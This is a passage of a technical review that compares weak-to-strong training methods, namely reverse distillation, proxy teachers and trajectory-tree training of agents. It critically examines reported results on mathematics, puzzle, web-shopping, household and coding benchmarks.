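If the student in the two-token example writes the right token and its answer has an advantage of +1, GRPO raises the right token's logit by 0.6 and lowers the wrong token's by 0.6, before scaling by the learning rate. With only two tokens, the whole update lies along the shift, so the default λ of 0.5 increases the size of both changes to 0.9. With a full vocabulary, usually only part of the update lies along the shift, and λ leaves the rest unchanged.

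The method also enlarges updates that go against the shift. If an answer containing a token that the teacher learned to favour is penalised under the answer key, the student moves away from that token faster. So the teacher's shift affects how fast the student moves towards or away from such tokens, but the student's own rewards determine which way it moves.

Updates against the shift are less reliable early in training, when the student still writes poor answers, so the method phases in their amplification over the first 30 to 75 updates. The method needs to amplify both kinds of update. In tests, amplifying only the updates that agreed with the shift brought quick gains, but answers then grew towards the length limit and accuracy fell. Amplifying only the opposing updates soon reduced accuracy to almost zero.

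The researchers compared the method with plain distillation, GRPO alone, and KDRL, which combines the two. The teachers had 3B to 8B parameters and the students 7B to 14B. The trained students' scores (in %) average five checkpoints during training, so they depend on how fast a student learned as well as where it finished:

| | Mathematics | Logic and word puzzles | Programming | Visual tool use |
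|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.2 | 67.7 |
| Student, untrained | 26.0 | 5.0 | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| Plain distillation | 39.4 | 42.8 | 38.5 | 65.6 |
| GRPO on the student | 39.4 | 41.8 | 35.8 | 64.4 |
| KDRL | 44.0 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 64.7 |
| Reverse distillation | 51.9 | 55.2 | 40.1 | 67.5 |

Reverse distillation scored highest in all four areas, beating GRPO by 3 to 13 points and plain distillation by 2 to 12. Its average for visual tool use was just below the teacher's score, but its final checkpoint reached 70.0%. It needed 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO to reach the teacher's level.

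The student that outperformed four specialist teachers also learned from verified rewards. It averaged 58.8%, compared with 44.7% for the specialists and 47.7% for a student trained by GRPO on the same mixture of puzzles.

All the teachers scored higher than their students did before training. For mathematics and the puzzles, the researchers chose teacher checkpoints that scored above the untrained student but below what the student could reach with GRPO. On Knights & Knaves, a set of puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, a teacher that scored 29% helped a student improve from 11% to about 88%.

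The largest mathematics gain may also come partly from Qwen3's thinking mode. The researchers had switched this mode off but noticed that longer answers could bring back some of its behaviour and cause sudden jumps in accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with base models, where the effect was weaker, reverse distillation averaged 24.3% and GRPO 20.9%, a lead of 3.5 points instead of 12.5. The proxy-teacher experiments used the same 8B student with thinking switched off, so part of its rise from 17.0% to 51.8% may have the same cause.

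Reverse distillation takes 11.9% more time and 10.2% more memory than GRPO, not counting the teacher's training. If the compute per update is proportional to model size, the 75 updates that produced the mathematics teacher used about as much compute as 37 student updates, a modest addition to the student's 150. For programming, 435 updates of an 8B teacher used about as much as 250 updates of the 14B student, more than the student's entire run. For visual tool use, training the teacher used about as much as 190 student updates, while the student's own run was 225. In those two cases, the method saves compute only if the teacher already exists or is used for several students.

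### The methods compared on the same tasks

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* also compares all three methods with the same 4B teachers and 8B students. The scores (in %) average AIME 2024, Knights & Knaves and a string puzzle:

| Method | Average | Correct answers used to train the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 13.2 | – |
| Direct-OPD | 37.8 | No |
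| GRPO on the student | 45.4 | Yes |
| Plain distillation | 45.7 | No |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's correct traces | 48.6 | Yes |
| Proxy teacher | 49.2 | No |
| GRPO starting with the teacher's answers | 54.2 | Yes |
| Reverse distillation | 60.8 | Yes |

Direct-OPD finished below the teachers' average of 44.0% and did worse than plain distillation. Feng and colleagues had found the opposite with R1-Distill-7B. Here the student started about 31 points behind the teachers, so it had much to gain by copying them.

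The settings probably hurt Direct-OPD as well. At equal strength, its ideal target matches the proxy teacher's, but its α started at 2.5, which makes *s* 0.4, while the proxy teacher used *s* = 1. In the two-token example, these strengths give the right token probabilities of 0.53 and 0.72, respectively. The description of the comparison also mentions no shorter answer limit for Direct-OPD. If the general settings applied, its mathematics answers could run to 20,480 tokens, ten times the limit that Feng and colleagues had chosen because longer answers made the shift unreliable.

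The proxy teacher beat GRPO by 3.8 points without using an answer key for the student. It beat simple fine-tuning on the teacher's correct traces by only 0.6 points, although the gap was 7.5 points on AIME. Mixing the teacher's answers into the early stages of GRPO worked better than either method that relied on the shift alone.

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, report less favourable results for the proxy teacher. They used one teacher stronger than the student and one weaker, and measured pass@16 on 173 competition problems. With JustRL-1.5B as the strong teacher, the proxy method scored 72.8%, compared with 75.1% for a standard form of distillation from the strong teacher alone and 77.5% for the researchers' own method. With Qwen3 models of three sizes, the proxy method scored 57.8% and the researchers' method 65.3%.

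The gaps between the researchers' method and the proxy teacher are 8 and 13 problems, and in the JustRL experiment the proxy method was ahead on another test, Omni-Math (25.5% against 23.8%). The pairs were also not the same model before and after reinforcement learning. JustRL was trained from the student itself, so adding the shift between the two to the student would have recreated JustRL. The researchers instead contrasted JustRL with a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

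A more serious failure came with Llama models on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The 3B student gave an exact answer 54.2% of the time before training, but only 3.4% of the time after training with the proxy teacher. Most of its answers began with the wrong symbol, so the grader rejected them. The strong teacher had given this symbol a probability of only 1.25%, but the proxy teacher raised it to 71.1%. Even when grading ignored the symbol, the score was only 34.7%.

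The ratio of two models' probabilities for a token can produce such errors when both probabilities are small. If one model gives the token 1% and the other gives it 0.01%, the ratio is 100. With *s* = 1, that ratio would raise the token's probability in the student from 2% to about 67%.

Hou and colleagues avoid this by using a token only if the student's probability lies between those of the two teachers, with a gap of at least 5 percentage points on each side. This excludes tokens that are unlikely under every model. It would also exclude the right token in the worked example, because the student's 0.40 is above the teacher's 0.30. Their method is therefore unsuitable for a student that is stronger than its best teacher.

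### Where correct answers enter

A shift produced by reinforcement learning depends on the answers used to reward the small model. After that, Direct-OPD and the proxy teacher need only questions to train the student, so in principle they could work on problems that have no answer key. Feng and colleagues used only questions in the transfer, but these were ordinary mathematics problems. A harder test would use a subject in which nobody could have rewarded the small model. The gains on GPQA-Diamond after mathematics training are encouraging, although plain distillation also produced most of them.

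Choosing a strength or an answer limit still requires some problems with known answers, because the average shift predicts accuracy poorly. Contrasting two sizes of model requires no new reinforcement learning, and so no known answers for that training, but contrasting hints requires a correct solution to each problem.

Reverse distillation needs correct answers first for the teacher and then for the student. These answers help the student only if it sometimes succeeds. In one test with a 1.7B student and a larger teacher, most of the student's answers to Knights & Knaves were invalid, so the answers in each group usually earned the same reward and there was no update to amplify. The student stayed below 20%, while plain distillation reached 40.5%.

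### When a small model's shift is wrong for a larger one

A small model's gains from reinforcement learning should transfer well if they consist of habits that help models of any size. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* examined the 1% of tokens that reinforcement learning had strengthened most in 200 mathematics solutions. Planning made up 15.7% of these tokens, compared with 8.6% of all tokens, while carrying out calculations made up 24.0%, compared with 40.7% of all tokens. Better planning presumably helps larger models too.

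But reinforcement learning also teaches a small model to work around its own weaknesses, which a larger student may not share. Suppose the small model solves more problems by splitting them into cases than by a direct method, and training lowers its use of the direct method from 60% to 20%. A larger student that also starts at 60% would drop to 20% after applying the shift. If the student solves 90% of problems with the direct method and 70% by cases, its accuracy would fall from 82% to 74%.

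In a milder case, from a solution to an AIME 2025 problem, the 8B student could reach the total of 2,016 directly, but the 4B teacher's shift favoured a token that led to an extra sum, 252 + 504 = 756. Both routes gave the right total. Since the student's direct answer was correct, reverse distillation strengthened its move away from the teacher's longer route. A method that relied on the shift alone would have encouraged the extra sum.

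Answer length can cause larger drops in score, even with an answer key. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, the 4B teacher's answers became much shorter early in its training. The shift therefore strongly favoured short answers, and the 8B student stopped improving at 52.5%, below GRPO alone. When the researchers instead measured the shift from step 30 of the teacher's training, after its answers had done most of their shortening, the student reached 89.5%. A similar change on a matrix puzzle raised the score from 81.5% to 96.0%.

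If the teacher's verifier favoured some kind of wrong answer, the shift can also carry that bias. Direct-OPD and the proxy teacher would pass it on unchecked. Reverse distillation would correct it only if the student's verifier did not share it.

All three methods need full token probabilities from both versions of the small model, and the models must share a vocabulary. The successful transfers used Qwen models or models built on them, and no student had more than 14B parameters. Larger students may need to learn different things from those a small model learned. In the Direct-OPD experiments, Qwen3-4B gained about half as much as Qwen3-1.7B from the same shift, but it started with a much higher score and had less room to improve.

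## Agents trained on the trajectories of weaker agents

Training on trajectories requires only a record of what a weaker agent saw and did and a score for how each attempt ended, whereas transferring a policy shift requires token probabilities from two versions of a small model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried training on trajectories in simulated shopping, science experiments and household chores, mainly with Llama2-7B as the teacher and Llama2-13B as the student.

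All three environments are text simulations. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and buys a product, and its score depends on how well the product matches the requested features and price. In ScienceWorld, it carries out elementary experiments, such as testing whether something conducts electricity, and earns points for each subgoal it reaches. In ALFWorld, it finds, heats, cleans and puts away household objects, and scores 1 if it completes the task and 0 otherwise.

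### How mistakes add up

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, had already trained agents in these environments. Their expert demonstrations averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop, 10.1 in ALFWorld and 14.4 in ScienceWorld. Errors compound as they do in written solutions, so small improvements in accuracy per step help more on longer tasks. If every step has to be right, increasing that accuracy from 95% to 97% raises the completion rate from 77% to 86% on five-step tasks and from 49% to 65% on 14-step tasks.

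Real tasks sometimes leave more room to recover from a mistake than this. A shopping agent that clicks on the wrong product can go back and search again, but buying the wrong product ends the attempt, however sensible the earlier steps were.

A mistake also puts the agent in a situation that expert demonstrations may not cover, because experts rarely make that mistake. An agent that has only imitated experts then has no example of what to do next, so one error tends to lead to another. In one WebShop task, the expert-trained 13B model kept repeating the same wrong actions and scored 0. A weaker agent's attempts contain many more examples of situations that follow a mistake.

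The environment also scores each attempt, which in mathematics takes an answer key.

### Merging the attempts into a tree

Ye, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the 7B teacher on expert demonstrations. The teacher then attempted each training task several times, with different sampling settings to make the attempts vary, and the environment scored every attempt.

The researchers merged the attempts at each task into a *trajectory tree*. Two attempts share a branch as long as they contain the same actions after similar observations. A program compares observations by their sentence embeddings, but actions must match exactly, so searches for "nutmeg concealer" and "concealer nutmeg" start separate branches.

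One of the paper's WebShop tasks asks for a nutmeg concealer for dark circles and sensitive skin, priced under $40. Suppose the weak agent makes these four attempts (the attempts and scores are invented):

| Attempt | Search | Product | What follows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "nutmeg concealer" | A | Selects the nutmeg shade, then buys | 1.0 |
| 2 | "nutmeg concealer" | A | Buys without selecting a shade | 0.5 |
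| 3 | "nutmeg concealer" | B | Buys | 0.6 |
| 4 | "concealer" | C | Buys | 0.2 |

The tree splits in three places. The first split is the search, where attempts that searched for "nutmeg concealer" average 0.7 and those that used the other search average 0.2. After the better search, attempts that clicked product A average 0.75 and those that clicked product B average 0.6. After clicking A, selecting the shade leads to 1.0 and buying immediately leads to 0.5.

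### Training on the tree

One way to use the tree is to make a preference pair at each split, with the better continuation as the chosen one, and train the student with DPO. The two trajectories in a pair share all their steps up to the split, which can be called *h*. When DPO compares their probabilities, the shared part cancels:

log *p*(*h*, better) − log *p*(*h*, worse) = log *p*(better | *h*) − log *p*(worse | *h*)

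Training on attempts 1 and 2 therefore affects only what the student does after clicking on A, which is where the weak agent went wrong. Training on a random pair, such as attempts 1 and 4, makes every step of one attempt more likely relative to every step of the other, including steps that made no difference.

Comparing whole attempts can also produce conflicting training signals about the same step. The search for "nutmeg concealer" would be in the chosen trajectory of one pair and the rejected trajectory of another. *TGPO* (2025), a method for training web agents, merges equivalent states from different trajectories to remove such conflicts.

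The other way is to search the tree for a good path and have the student imitate it by ordinary fine-tuning. Ye, Wang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. At each split, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

average score + γ × √(log(visits to the split) ÷ visits to the branch)

where γ sets how strongly the search favours branches it has rarely tried. With γ = 1, and with the original attempts counted as visits, product A has a value of 0.75 + 0.74 = 1.49 and product B 0.6 + 1.05 = 1.65. The search tries B first because it has fewer visits. B's score is still 0.6, so its value falls to 1.43 while A's rises to 1.58, and the search turns to A. There it selects the shade, which raises A's average to 0.83. As the visits continue, A's average approaches 1.0 and the search settles on attempt 1.

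The search can correct a misleading average. If attempt 2 had scored 0.1 instead of 0.5, product A would have averaged 0.55, less than B, and a pair based on averages would have taught the student to choose B. One more visit to A in which the agent selects the shade would raise A's average to 0.7. This may partly explain why tree search worked better than preference pairs in the experiments.

Every complete path through the search tree follows actions that the weak agent took in one of its attempts, so the search mostly selects an existing attempt, although Ye, Wang and colleagues describe it as combining the best nodes of the tree. With only a handful of attempts per task, one could simply take the attempt with the highest score. The paper does not report how well a student trained on the highest-scoring attempts would do, so it is unclear what the search adds.

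### Results in the three environments

The average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher (7B) | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| 13B model trained on expert demonstrations | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| ... and then on pairs of its own attempts | 52.0 | 54.9 | 53.7 |
| ... with the best of eight attempts counted | 52.3 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| 13B student, tree pairs | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
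| 13B student, tree search | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

The ceiling is the expert-trained 13B model after further training on pairs that prefer the expert's trajectories to its own.

The student trained by tree search beat its teacher by 10 to 17 points and the expert-trained model by 5 to 6. On ScienceWorld it also passed the ceiling. In all three environments, its normal score was higher than the expert-trained model's best of eight attempts. If elicitation had only made the model more reliable, its score should have stayed below what it could already reach in eight attempts. However, the expert-trained model gained little from the extra attempts, probably because they were very similar, and more varied sampling might have raised its best-of-eight score.

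The paper's text does not always match these results. It puts the largest gain of tree pairs over the weak teacher at 4.3%, but the table shows gains of 6 to 14 points. It also reports success rates of up to 99% on WebShop, where the average reward is 56.9. "Success" here cannot mean a perfect score, because a 99% success rate would then make the average reward at least 99.

The ALFWorld test has 134 tasks, so the scores correspond to 69 completed tasks for the expert-trained model, 75 for the student trained on tree pairs, 77 for the student trained by tree search and 79 for the ceiling. If the results are independent, the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is as large as the tree-search student's gain over the expert-trained model.

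Ye, Wang and colleagues also ran the comparison with the expert-trained model on five random seeds, and report p-values of 0.0003 for tree pairs and 0.0001 for tree search. These tests suggest that the gains don't come from a lucky seed, but they don't show that the gains would hold on a different set of tasks. Each ALFWorld score in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 134, so the scores probably come from single runs.

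### Low baselines

The expert-trained models did much worse than similar models in earlier work. Song and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert demonstrations, and it scored 63.1 on WebShop and 67.2 on ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks. Both scores are higher than the ceiling that Ye, Wang and colleagues report for a model nearly twice the size.

The ScienceWorld ceiling looks especially low. It comes from a method introduced by Song and colleagues, which trains an agent on pairs of expert successes and its own failures. With Llama-2-13B, they raised the score on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks by 11 points, from 57.6 to 68.6. Ye, Wang and colleagues' ceiling is only 3.3 points above their expert-trained model. The two papers used slightly different sets of test tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Passing this ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a weak teacher's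 data can be better than expert data.

One possible cause is that Ye, Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, at the same learning rate as Song and colleagues. LoRA often needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. If the baselines were undertrained, more training on almost any good trajectories might have helped, and some of the gain would not depend on the weak teacher. Training a student for longer on the expert demonstrations would have tested this.

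### Where expert help entered

Ye, Wang and colleagues trained their weak teacher on expert demonstrations for about 1,800 WebShop tasks, 1,500 ScienceWorld tasks and 3,100 ALFWorld tasks, though they describe their results as coming from purely weak supervision. The environment then scored all the teacher's attempts, and those scores determined which branches the student learned to prefer. Someone had to write the scoring rules and specify the right product or outcome for each task.

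A weak agent can supply good data if the student learns from the best of several attempts at each task. The weak teacher completes 44.8% of ALFWorld's test tasks. If it had the same chance of success on every training task and its attempts were independent, at least one of six attempts would succeed on 97% of the tasks. The true figure must be lower, because real attempts are less independent and some tasks are much harder than others, but the student still learns from much better data than the 44.8% suggests.

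Song and colleagues tested how much an agent can learn from scores without expert demonstrations. Llama-2-7B-Chat initially scored 17.9 on WebShop. Fine-tuning on its own successful attempts raised this to 48.4, and adding preference training on its own better and worse attempts raised it to 51.2. Training on expert demonstrations alone gave 63.1. Preference training without the fine-tuning lowered the score from 17.9 to 12.5. So the environment's scores produced most of the improvement, but the agent needed decent trajectories to imitate before it could learn from comparisons with failures.

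The paper also doesn't state what the 13B student had trained on before it learned from the tree, so it is unclear how much expert help the student received directly. The analysis and later tables suggest that it started as the expert-trained model. In that case, the experiment shows that a weaker agent's attempts can improve a student after expert training, and the gain from tree search is 5 to 6 points. If the student started as the base model, the weak agent's best attempts were better training data than the expert demonstrations, which would be far more surprising.

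The loss function does not settle the question. The paper's formula penalises the student for moving away from the weak teacher, whereas DPO usually penalises a model for moving away from its own starting point. One result fits this formula. After training on tree pairs, the student's ScienceWorld score was 54.9 with the penalty weight β at 0.1, but 49.2 with β at 0.5. If the penalty had pulled the student towards the expert-trained 13B model, the score should have moved towards that model's 53.6, but it fell well below that, towards the teacher's 41.2.

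### A theorem that assumes good pairs

Ye, Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that training on tree pairs can beat training on expert demonstrations. After cancelling two terms, the theorem gives

student's score = best policy's score − *C* × √[(*D* + log(*N* ÷ δ)) ÷ *N*]

where *N* is the number of pairs, *D* is the divergence of the best policy from the weak teacher, δ is the allowed chance that the result fails, and *C* is a constant. As *N* grows, the last term shrinks to zero. According to the theorem, then, a student with enough pairs would become as good as the best policy, however poor its teacher.

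This follows because the proof assumes most of what it needs to show. It assumes that some policy better than the expert-trained model agrees with every pair, and that the pairs are informative, meaning that a student that fits them better also scores higher on the task. The paper acknowledges that a wide variety of attempts does not guarantee this. The example with product B shows how it can fail, since an agent that always bought the right concealer would disagree with a pair that prefers B.

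The proof outline also contains a penalty of β × *D*, which does not shrink as the number of pairs grows. The theorem omits this penalty, although β was fixed at 0.1 or 0.5 in the experiments.

Ye, Wang and colleagues also say that a student whose pairs carry no information stays at the level of the expert-trained model. Their loss function implies that training would instead move the student towards the weak teacher, because only the penalty would be left.

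### Other students and weaker teachers

The researchers repeated the experiment with newer models:

| Student and teacher | Environment | Teacher | Expert-trained student | Tree pairs | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B | WebShop | 47.1 | 60.8 | 61.3 | 63.7 |
| Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B | WebShop | 51.0 | 60.8 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B | ScienceWorld | 53.6 | 59.5 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
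| Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B | ALFWorld | 51.5 | 59.7 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 65.5 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 58.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 65.7 |

Tree search improved on the expert-trained student every time, by 2.9 to 8.4 points. That consistency across two model families is better evidence than any single comparison. Tree pairs also helped every time, but by only 0.5 to 3.2 points. For Qwen2.5-14B on ALFWorld, the gain was one extra task out of 134.

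A weaker teacher gave a smaller benefit. On WebShop, tree search raised Llama3-8B's score by 4.5 points with Llama2-13B as the teacher and by 2.9 points with Llama2-7B. Llama2-7B helped even though it scored almost 14 points below the student. But two teachers in one environment are too few to establish the steady relationship between teacher quality and gain that the paper claims.

Scores rose and then fell as the number of attempts per task used to build the trees increased from three to ten. On ScienceWorld, tree search scored 57.6 with five attempts, 58.2 with six and 54.9 with seven. On ALFWorld, scores began to fall after seven attempts.

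It is hard to see why a seventh attempt would lower the score so much, since it gives the search one more path to choose from and removes none. Poor attempts can lower a good branch's average, as in the concealer example, but the search should correct for this. With 211 test tasks, a three-point drop could easily be chance. The headline ScienceWorld score is also the highest of those three, so it is probably somewhat inflated. Five attempts would still have beaten the ceiling, but seven would not.

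### How much the failures taught

The best results depend less on failed attempts than the paper's title suggests. In tree search, the student imitates only the selected path, and the failures just steer the search away from bad branches. The method that trains directly on failures, tree pairs, produces smaller gains.

To test whether the tree improves the pairs, Ye, Wang and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on random pairs of better and worse attempts in ALFWorld. Its score rose from 59.7 (80 tasks) to 60.4 (81 tasks). The model scored 61.9 (83 tasks) with tree pairs and 65.7 (88 tasks) with tree search. The researchers expected this order, but a two-task lead for tree pairs over random pairs is very weak evidence that the tree helps.

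Song and colleagues have stronger evidence that an agent can learn from failures, although their successful examples came from experts. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert trajectories paired with the agent's own failures, its score on unfamiliar tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.0 in ScienceWorld and from 67.2 to 72.4 in ALFWorld. When they instead added the agent's own successes to the expert demonstrations, without any failures, it scored 54.3 and 66.4.

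Song and colleagues also tried comparing single actions, which is close to the idea behind tree pairs. The agent followed the expert up to some step and then chose its own action, and they used the final score to label that action good or bad. With the usual settings, this reduced the WebShop score from 63.1 to 8.3. With a learning rate ten times lower and a stronger penalty, the score was 62.8, still below the 67.4 from comparing whole trajectories. They suspect that the final score is a poor measure of one action. An agent may make a good choice and then fail later for another reason.

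Tree pairs may be more stable because they compare everything that follows the split, not just one action. But they have the same problem when each branch contains only one or two attempts. In the concealer example, a single careless purchase made product A look worse than product B.

Repeating the process eventually stopped helping, as it did with preference pairs built from mathematics solutions. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the agent improved on WebShop and ScienceWorld for two rounds of exploring and training, then got worse. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and after the second the agent did worse than it had when trained on expert demonstrations alone. They attribute these declines to overfitting, because every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories.

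### A weaker teacher for a coding agent

Outside these simulations, there is very little evidence on training agents with weaker teachers. Most work on training coding agents uses teachers that are stronger than the student. *SWE-smith* (2025) fine-tunes a student on the successful trajectories of an expert model, and *SWE-Next* (2026) trains 7B and 14B students on trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini.

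The exception is an experiment in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30B parameters and uses about 3B of them for each token. Before training, it solved 199 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which require repairs to real software projects. The weak teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, has fewer total parameters but solved almost as many tasks (192).

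To create training tasks, another copy of the student's base model inserts bugs into working software. The student and the teacher each try to repair each bug four times, and a repair counts only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. If the student fails all four times and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's successful repairs. The student then tries again, and the tasks it now sometimes solves, but less often than the teacher, go into GRPO training.

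This uses the teacher only where it does better than the student, so the teacher's overall score need not be higher than the student's. It also addresses a problem with GRPO on hard tasks. In an early trial, the student failed all four attempts on 47 of 63 tasks and passed all four on three, leaving only 13 with the mixed results GRPO needs. A stronger teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 17 of the 47 at least once. A weak teacher would presumably solve fewer, but any it solved would still be tasks from which the student had learned nothing on its own.

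Of the 688 test tasks that all three models completed without technical failures, the teacher solved 192, the untrained student 195 and the trained student 208. The student's gain of 13 tasks, or 1.9 percentage points, could be chance. In a similar run with the stronger teacher, the trained student solved 65 tasks that the untrained student had failed, and failed 44 that it had solved. If about as many results changed here, the net gain of 13 tasks would have a standard error of around 10.

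Liang and colleagues also point out that the trained student solved 25 tasks that neither original model had solved. Chance could account for some of these, because the models sample their actions at random and a second run of the untrained student would also have solved some tasks that it missed the first time. There is also no matching run in which the student trained only on its own attempts. In the paper's main experiments, self-play without the teacher's guidance raised the score by 1.4 points over several rounds, including an initial round of training on another model's trajectories.

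It is also hard to see how so few updates could have changed the student much, unless the reported learning rate is a misprint. One round of the main experiment consisted of five fine-tuning updates and nine GRPO updates, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Ye, Wang and colleagues used a rate at least 200 times higher when they trained with LoRA.

*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) combines a teacher with GRPO differently. The weight on the teacher's guidance depends on the overall gap in ability between teacher and student. It falls to zero as the student catches up, and training then continues with GRPO alone. A teacher that started out behind the student would presumably have no influence, even on tasks where it did better.

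### Stronger agents are not always better teachers

As in mathematics, a teacher's score poorly predicts how well its students will do. Liang and colleagues compared three teachers that scored 38.5%, 44.6% and 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro. After two rounds, their students scored 31.7%, 31.8% and 31.1%. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that the gains from its method for constructing coding trajectories differed by at most 0.2 points between two teachers.

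Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, likewise found that the model with the best benchmark scores is not necessarily the best teacher. They also improved their training data by keeping the trajectories with more turns. Longer trajectories may show more checking and recovery from errors, though they may also just come from harder tasks.

All these teachers were considerably more capable than their students. The results show that a modest teacher may be good enough for a weaker student, but not that an agent can learn from a less capable one.

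### Longer tasks

Environment scores should remain useful on longer tasks, because a program can still run the tests after an agent has worked on a repair for hours. The bigger problem is that the weak agent may rarely succeed. If it succeeds 1% of the time instead of 45%, six attempts will include a success on only about 6% of tasks. When the score is pass or fail, every branch in a tree of failures scores the same, so the tree yields no preference pairs and tree search has no success to find. Partial scores, like those for subgoals in ScienceWorld, would still distinguish better failures from worse ones.

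Trees may also become less useful as the agent's actions become more varied. Household commands such as opening a cupboard often recur word for word, but two agents rarely write exactly the same code. If actions had to match exactly, most coding attempts would split at the first edit, and the pairs would be little different from random ones.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* avoids the matching problem by having the agent in training make several attempts that continue from the same earlier steps. This gets more attempts out of a fixed budget of tokens or tool calls, and comparing these attempts gives a signal about individual steps even though only the outcome earns a reward. A weak teacher could supply the earlier steps and let the student continue from them, which would also give the student practice in recovering from another agent's mistakes. No one appears to have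 tested this with a teacher weaker than its student.
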